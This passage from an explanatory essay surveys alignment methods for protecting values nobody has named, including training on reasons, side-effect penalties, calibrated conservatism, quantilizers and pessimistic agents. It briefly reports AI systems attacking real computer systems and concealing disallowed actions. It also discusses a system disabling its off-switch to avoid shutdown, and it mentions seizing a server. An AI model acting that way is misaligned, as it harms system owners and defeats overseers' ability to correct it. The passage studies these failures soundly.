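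In the revision, OpenAI also removed some terms, retiring most of its detailed style guidance and leaving style to adapt to what people prefer. The retired guidance included sections on curiosity and on loving humanity, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. The GPT-4o protest somewhat supports this objection, because a system that relies on people's expressed preferences may lose a quality like warmth before people say they want it.

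### Do reasons carry further than cases?

All of this depends on whether training can produce judgement that holds up in new situations. Anthropic is trying to produce such judgement by explaining its reasons to the model. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a long document that describes how the company wants its model Claude to act and explains why in detail. Amanda Askell, the document's main author, told Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that it explains what matters so that Claude can use good judgement in difficult cases.

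The most direct test of this approach is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), a set of experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. In one, the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the model's own misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

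Giving advice is very different from acting under temptation, so the model can't have succeeded by remembering similar cases. The failure in the audits is also what we would expect if training on cases taught the model mainly about those cases. This is good evidence that some kinds of training generalize further than others.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave a gloomier account of Anthropic's experience. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because they help with different decisions. Kutasov and colleagues compared methods under controlled conditions, so their result is useful for choosing between methods. Lindsey described how training has tended to turn out, without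 a controlled comparison, and that description is the better guide to how much to rely on training. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. People have long had words for both kinds of conduct, so these failures are a bad sign for training AI to hold values that nobody has described.

Training against specific tests can also improve behavior beyond those tests when somebody selects for it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that searched for training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to raise the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents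 hadn't used, in longer audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. As the title suggests, the agents needed failures that people had already defined and learned to measure.

The same limit applies to the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, because researchers can score misbehaviour only if they know what to look for. A closer test for unnamed attributes would be to remove references to one familiar value, such as privacy, from a model's training text, teach the model the reasons behind other values, and see whether it protects privacy anyway. This would take a lot of work because ordinary text is full of references to privacy, but it might be feasible with a small model.

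### Inheriting the community's omissions

A system that fills gaps from existing norms will miss whatever those norms miss. In the formula for the vase, an attribute that nobody has conceived has almost no effect, because the probability that the community will condemn its loss is close to zero. The system predicts the community's reaction correctly and still does the damage. The analyst who left an unimagined value out of the decision about the land made the same error.

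Carmita Wood's case shows how bad this can be. Suppose the office that handled her claim for unemployment benefits had used a system that perfectly predicted how people would judge the office's decisions. It would have recommended denying her claim, since few people at the time would have criticized the denial. Making a less accurate system better at prediction would only have brought its recommendations closer to the norms of the day.

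Norms apply beyond the cases people had in mind when they formed them. No one needs a rule about vases, because a general rule against breaking other people's things covers them. Warren and Brandeis argued for a right to privacy partly from what judges had already decided about letters, etchings and broken confidences. A system that understood such principles well might likewise protect an attribute nobody had mentioned, if it resembled something people already protect. This is probably the best argument for teaching a system the reasons behind norms, since a reason shows what a new case would have to share with the old ones.

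Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also want a system to learn how to read norms, whatever they are, so that when a community starts to condemn something, the system can respond before any engineer adds a term. That would shorten the delay between naming a loss and acting on it, but it wouldn't shorten the time people take to notice the loss, and might even lengthen it. People learn what is normal partly from what they see around them. If more of what they see comes from systems that act on existing norms, an omission in those norms may start to seem normal, as the smaller fish stocks did to each new generation of Pauly's scientists.

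## Limiting optimization in directions nobody has named

A system that predicts its community's judgement can't protect an attribute the community has never noticed. Some researchers have therefore tried leaving the objective incomplete and limiting how much the system changes everything else, so that nobody has to name what the limit protects. But limiting change requires measuring it, and most of these schemes still depend on a description of the world to do so. An attribute missing from that description may be left unprotected.

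### Holding everything else still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the simplest version, a system that keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, provided the proxy weighs the mentioned attributes correctly. The recommender whose overseer cannot name well-being would reach a utility of 33.4 and stay there, even if nobody stopped it at the right moment.

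In the model, the system can hold any attribute constant because the full list of attributes is built in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this would be hard for a real robot, which would have to avoid affecting a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

In the published reviews of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, one referee thought the rule might be a bad idea even if it were easy to follow. Suppose a tree is growing nearby and its height isn't in the proxy. To keep the height constant, the system would have to keep cutting the tree. The rule therefore suits only a world in which nothing changes unless the system changes it. After reading the reply, the referee still considered this the main problem with the proposal.

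A system that held the tree's rate of growth constant would leave the tree alone, so the system's behavior depends on which variables must stay the same. If the designer of a feed requires the exact set of posts to stay the same, the system can't improve anything. If only the number of posts and their average length must stay the same, the system may replace every post by a friend with one by a stranger. To choose something between these extremes, the designer needs some idea of what readers could lose.

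### Keeping the same states within reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replace the strict rule with a penalty:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot making an omelette still breaks eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it goes around a vase if the detour barely reduces its reward.

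Their measure of deviation, *relative reachability*, compares how easily the system can reach each possible state now with how easily it could from the baseline, and averages the losses:

deviation = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0).

In the simplest case, R is 1 if the system can reach x and 0 if it can't. For example, a robot may be in a room with two vases that it can break but not mend. The room has four possible states, all reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase makes two states unreachable, a deviation of 0.5, and breaking both makes three unreachable, a deviation of 0.75. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum of 1 in both cases, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

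Nobody has to tell the robot that vases matter, but its description of the room has to include them. If it records only the robot's own position, breaking both vases incurs no penalty. The level of detail also affects the penalty. Suppose the left vase holds flowers that the robot can arrange in ten ways. The room then has 22 states, and breaking the left vase puts 20 of them out of reach, for a deviation of 0.91, while breaking the right one still gives 0.5. The description gives the vases different weights that nobody chose. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by importance, perhaps using human feedback, but people can give such feedback only about differences they recognize.

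The choice of baseline raises the growing-tree problem again. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a conveyor-belt restaurant takes a dish of sushi off the belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects the reward, then puts the vase back and lets it break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and tracking what follows from each to catch delayed effects.

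Penalizing side effects by comparison with doing nothing works only if doing nothing is harmless. In one example, a driver on a winding road would crash by doing nothing. The penalty therefore doesn't count coffee that the driver spills, since the crash would have spilled it too. For a recommendation feed, doing nothing might mean keeping yesterday's ranking, using chronological order or showing an empty page, and each gives a different penalty.

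Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability with this baseline performed well in all the small grid worlds they tested. But for each world they tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. An overseer who can't name an attribute doesn't have such a score. The exact method also has to compare every pair of states, which makes it impractical for larger environments.

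### Keeping other goals within reach

*Attainable utility preservation* extends the idea from states to goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the observation that designers can correct an objective after seeing its results, but that the correction comes too late if the system has already broken expensive equipment. Their system therefore pays a penalty for changing its own ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. It maximizes

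R(s, a) − λ × (sum of |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|) ÷ (sum of Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)).

R is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is how much the system could achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could.

Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 8 and 2 if a factory robot does nothing. Driving straight across the floor earns a reward of 1 but damages a machine, which changes the three values to 4, 8 and 1. The changes add up to 7, which is 0.35 of the original total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the direct route scores 1 − 0.67 × 0.35 = 0.77. A detour that earns 0.9 and leaves the three values unchanged scores higher.

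The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. A system about to be shut down could raise its ability to pursue almost any goal by disabling the off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

The auxiliary goals don't need to resemble what the overseer wants. Breaking a machine hinders every goal that requires it, and Turner and colleagues argue that these goals will often include the one the overseer should have specified. They tested this with goals that assigned a random value to every state, and found that five were enough to discourage the side effect. They would have expected to need an enormous number if the effects on different goals were unrelated.

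A penalty on changes in what a system can achieve could protect some unnamed attributes. Digging up a valley changes what a machine could do there under almost any goal, so the penalty would be large even if nobody had named solastalgia, the distress people feel when their home environment is damaged. But the penalty measures only the system's own abilities. A recommender whose readers have become lonely may be just as able to fill a page, sell advertisements or pursue a hundred random goals that concern clicks, in which case its penalty would be close to zero.

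### Tests in larger worlds

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which did not affect its reward. The agent first explored at random, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large.

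The table compares this method with an agent that had no penalty. The last column describes a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its initial state.

| Task | Reward | Side effects | Simpler penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% as many | Also few side effects, but less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% as many | Fewer side effects, but less reward |
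| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many | Fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many | Usually no reward at all |

In the first three tasks, little changed unless the agent changed it, and the simpler penalty prevented side effects well. In the fourth, the world changed by itself, and the agent with the simpler penalty wandered erratically, which is a practical case of the referee's objection about the tree.

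The results also suggest that the auxiliary goal can't be completely arbitrary. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned number with a random combination of what the agent saw, the method reduced side effects only slightly in most tasks. A penalty that was too strong made the agent stop moving. The green cells were always visible, so the experiment tested an attribute that the objective omitted but the agent could see.

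The most recent extension replaces the auxiliary goals with opinions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several reviewers, which can be small language models, score each action the system might take. The penalty adds up how far each reviewer's score for an action differs from its score for a designated safe action. The weight λ on this penalty adjusts after every step:

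new λ = λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over n steps is at most

α + ((λ<sub>max</sub> − λ<sub>0</sub>) ÷ η + 1) ÷ n,

where λ<sub>0</sub> is the starting weight and λ<sub>max</sub> is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the safe action. If α and η are 0.1, λ<sub>max</sub> is 1 and λ<sub>0</sub> is 0, the limit is 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.111 after 1,000. The proof works for any sequence of situations, as long as the safe action never causes a loss and every other action gets a different score from at least one reviewer.

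They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that reward players for reaching their goals and record ethical violations along the way. Five small models reviewed the choices of a larger one, and only avoidable violations counted. These are the averages for one game:

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
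| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

In a separate test on coding tasks, the rate of harmful outputs also stayed close to the targets.

The method fails for a loss that nobody observes. The recorded loss is then zero, so λ falls by η × α at every step. If η and α are both 0.1, a λ of 1 reaches zero after 100 steps. In the basic version of the rule, λ then turns negative, and the system gets a bonus for departing from the safe action.

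But a tester who felt that an answer was off could enter a 1 without naming the problem, just as an overseer can send OFF because of a vague unease. Overman and Bayati show that even if reports come late, the limit on the average loss rises by only D ÷ n, as long as every loss comes to light within D steps. They consider the method less suitable for very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average.

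### Choosing from what people already do

A *quantilizer* limits optimization without measuring effects. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The designer supplies a trusted distribution over actions, such as how often a human would take each one. The system ranks these actions by its proxy objective and picks at random from the best fraction q, weighting each action by its probability under the trusted distribution.

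Discarding the rest multiplies the probability of any remaining action by at most 1/q. The expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution.

Suppose human editors have produced 1,000 rankings for a feed, all equally likely, and two of them would each do readers one unit of harm that nobody can describe. The expected harm from a random ranking is 0.002. With q at 0.01, the system picks at random among the ten rankings with the highest ad revenue. Even if both harmful rankings are among the ten, the expected harm is 0.2. A system that maximized revenue would always pick the highest-revenue ranking, which might be one of the harmful two.

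The proof doesn't depend on what the cost measures, so the limit applies even to losses nobody has named or noticed. Of the schemes that don't require a list of attributes, this one requires the least description of the world. The designer only has to describe the available actions and how often a trusted person would take them.

The protection comes at a price in performance. Suppose the editors' rankings are spread evenly between 0 and 100 on the proxy:

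| q | Average proxy score | Limit on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 2 |

The first step down the table gains 45 points and the next only 4.5, while the limit on harm grows tenfold each time. In the last row the limit is useless, since no ranking does more than one unit of harm. The system also never finds a ranking better than the best one the editors would produce. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm low in this sense, so a designer who wants a higher score has to accept a weaker limit.

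### When the trusted behaviour is already harmful

The limit is weak if the trusted distribution is already harmful. If the editors' rankings do readers 5 units of harm on average, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 may do up to 500. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the necessary assumption that teachers may forget some possible failures when they write a reward, but don't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

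That assumption is doubtful for an attribute without a name. The office that refused Carmita Wood's claim may have refused similar claims routinely, and a quantilizer that used the office's past decisions as its trusted distribution could have refused them even more often. The method is more reassuring for an attribute that people protect by habit. Editors who have never considered well-being may still avoid rankings that would damage it badly.

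The limit also weakens when the system chooses repeatedly. Suppose the editors publish a divisive ranking on one day in ten, at random, and readers come to harm only after ten such days in a row. When the editors choose, the chance of such a run in any given ten days is one in ten billion. If the divisive rankings are also the best tenth for revenue, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 picks one every day, and the harm is certain. Each choice makes a divisive ranking only ten times as likely, but ten choices make the full run 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely.

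If each day's harm depended only on that day's ranking, the daily limits would add up. The system could instead choose once among complete ten-day plans. The factor of 10 would then apply once to the whole period, so the harm would have a probability of at most one in a billion. But the system could no longer pick a high-revenue ranking every day, because the editors would almost never produce such a plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, an Alignment Forum post, extends quantilizing to repeated choices, assuming that harms are independent. It gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so computation isn't the main obstacle in small models.

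### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that avoids events that have never happened before. The agent starts with a large class of models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 99 percent. It then looks for the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. Sometimes it lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action instead.

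Their main safety result covers any event simple enough for a program to detect from the agent's history within fixed computational limits. The event might be a catastrophe that no designer has thought of. The proof has three steps.

1. The class contains the true world, and also a twin of it that behaves identically until the event happens and then gives zero reward for ever.
2. Until the event happens, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against the twin.
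3. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is among the models the agent considers. Any action that would trigger the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (c × w),

where w is the probability the agent first gives to the true world, and c is the probability of the twin relative to the true world. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a β of 0.99 gives a limit of 1,000, which is no protection at all. Reducing the risk to 5 percent takes a β of 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would in effect raise w, which helps. But c depends on the event, and an overseer can't calculate it for an event that nobody has described. For any given event some β is high enough, but the overseer can't tell whether the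 chosen β is high enough for the event that matters.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite this caution, the agent in the long run earns at least as much reward as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of ½. The mentor picks between them by flipping a fair coin, and the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

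The result protects precedent, whether good or bad. An action that would end readers' loneliness for the first time is as unprecedented as one that would make all of them lonely, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids both unless the mentor acts first. Once the mentor has caused an event, the guarantee no longer covers it. As with the quantilizer, the overseer relies on a trusted person's habits. Cohen and Hutter remark that a mentor might not recognize a disastrous sequence of actions but still be very unlikely to stumble into it, because it is so complicated. This is plausible for an elaborate plan to seize a server, but less so for a slow decline that ordinary editorial choices could cause.

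The proof also assumes that the true world is among the models. Cohen and Hutter can satisfy this by including every computable model, but then nobody can run the agent. They hope that practical approximations will keep some of its caution. An approximation that a company could run on a feed would have to consider far fewer models, perhaps only models of which posts people click. Those models might not include a twin that gives zero reward when readers become lonely, so the agent would have no reason to hesitate.
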